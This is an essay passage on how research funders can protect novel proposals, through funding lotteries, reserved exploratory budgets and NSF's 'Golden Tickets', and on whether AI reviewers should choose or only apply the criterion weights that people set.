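Funders can also protect unusual work by taking some of the choice away from reviewers. In a funding lottery, an AI or a person checks that each proposal is sound, and chance decides among those that pass. A novel proposal that passes has the same chance as a conventional one, whatever the reviewers' tastes. Like Registered Reports, which stop rewarding positive results, the lottery removes a reward that could distort what scientists do.

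*Breaking the gatekeepers* (Mangalam, 2025) cites a study by Jacob and Lefgren, who compared NIH applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off and found no significant difference in what they went on to publish. If reviewers can't tell such proposals apart, choosing among them by lottery would lose little. But the unsuccessful applicants may have found money elsewhere, which could also explain the result.

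A lottery gives nobody a reason to do better than the minimum, and it doesn't reward novelty, so cautious scientists may stay cautious. It also favours those who enter most often. NIH's limit of six applications a year per principal investigator, introduced partly because of AI-written applications, would help reduce that advantage.

Reserving part of the budget for exploratory work acts more directly on a field's mix of research. If 10% of applications are exploratory and the funder reserves 20% of its grants for them, exploratory applications will succeed more than twice as often as the rest. That should attract more of them until they make up about 20% of applications, as long as applicants can change direction easily. The weakness is that applicants can describe an ordinary project as exploratory much more easily than they can think of an exploratory one.

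NSF is trying several such ideas. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) announces more quick, short grants for exploratory work, with applications of only a few pages, and new ways to measure novelty. The agency will also experiment with "Golden Tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that the full panel might not support.

Such tickets would make use of the variety in human tastes. If one reviewer in ten would champion an odd proposal, a panel of five has a 41% chance of including at least one who would. If all five relied on the same AI, that chance would fall towards 10%. A reviewer could also use a ticket to help a friend, though Stone says every funded proposal must still be rigorous.

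There is little evidence yet on how scientists respond to these rules and review designs. In October 2026 NSF announced an Office of Metascience to study how research communities react to new ways of reviewing and funding, and said it would share the results.

### Who should set the weights

Some researchers think AI could correct human reviewers' mistakes. Mangalam argues that funders can audit an algorithm and adjust it, while committees rarely correct their biases even when they know about them. If human panels mark down bold proposals, a funder could set an AI reviewer to favour such proposals. Mangalam overstates how far panels penalise boldness, though, since Boudreau and colleagues found a penalty only for the most novel proposals.

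Funders can inspect the weight a formula gives each criterion, but a language model's judgements are harder to trace. Nagarajappa and colleagues point out that officials can follow a keyword rule's decision back to particular words, whereas a language model's answer depends on the prompt and on processes that nobody can easily read. Officials can still run experiments to measure how much weight a model gives each criterion. Before a call opened, a funder could give the model thousands of altered proposals, as AAAI's organisers did with papers, and see how the scores changed. No human panel would have time to score that many. The funder would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

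Making a model favour real novelty is harder than making it favour whatever looks novel. Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega warn that a model trained mainly on prestigious journals could reproduce the field's conservatism on a larger scale. They suggest adding rejected manuscripts that later proved influential to the training data. The data would also need many rejected manuscripts that led nowhere, or the model might learn to favour anything unusual.

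In *Fair or Flawed?*, Sikimić (2025) opposes fully automating research review. Judging research requires experts to keep updating both their knowledge and their values, and Sikimić thinks funders should not reduce that to a task for machines. An automated system could also neglect diversity and exploration, which matter to science as a whole even when they don't improve an individual proposal. Sikimić would accept AI as an addition to ordinary review, as long as reviewers can override its suggestions.

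This objection is strong against letting a model choose the weights, but weaker against having it apply weights that people chose. If a funder's scientific council votes to give novelty a weight of 40%, the council has made the value judgement. The rule may still work badly for a proposal that nobody on the council foresaw, which is a good reason to allow overrides.

However, if reviewers mostly use overrides against proposals that seem strange to them, the funder will end up with the same caution it was trying to correct. The funder could check for this by recording every override and seeing whether novel proposals lost more from them than conventional ones.
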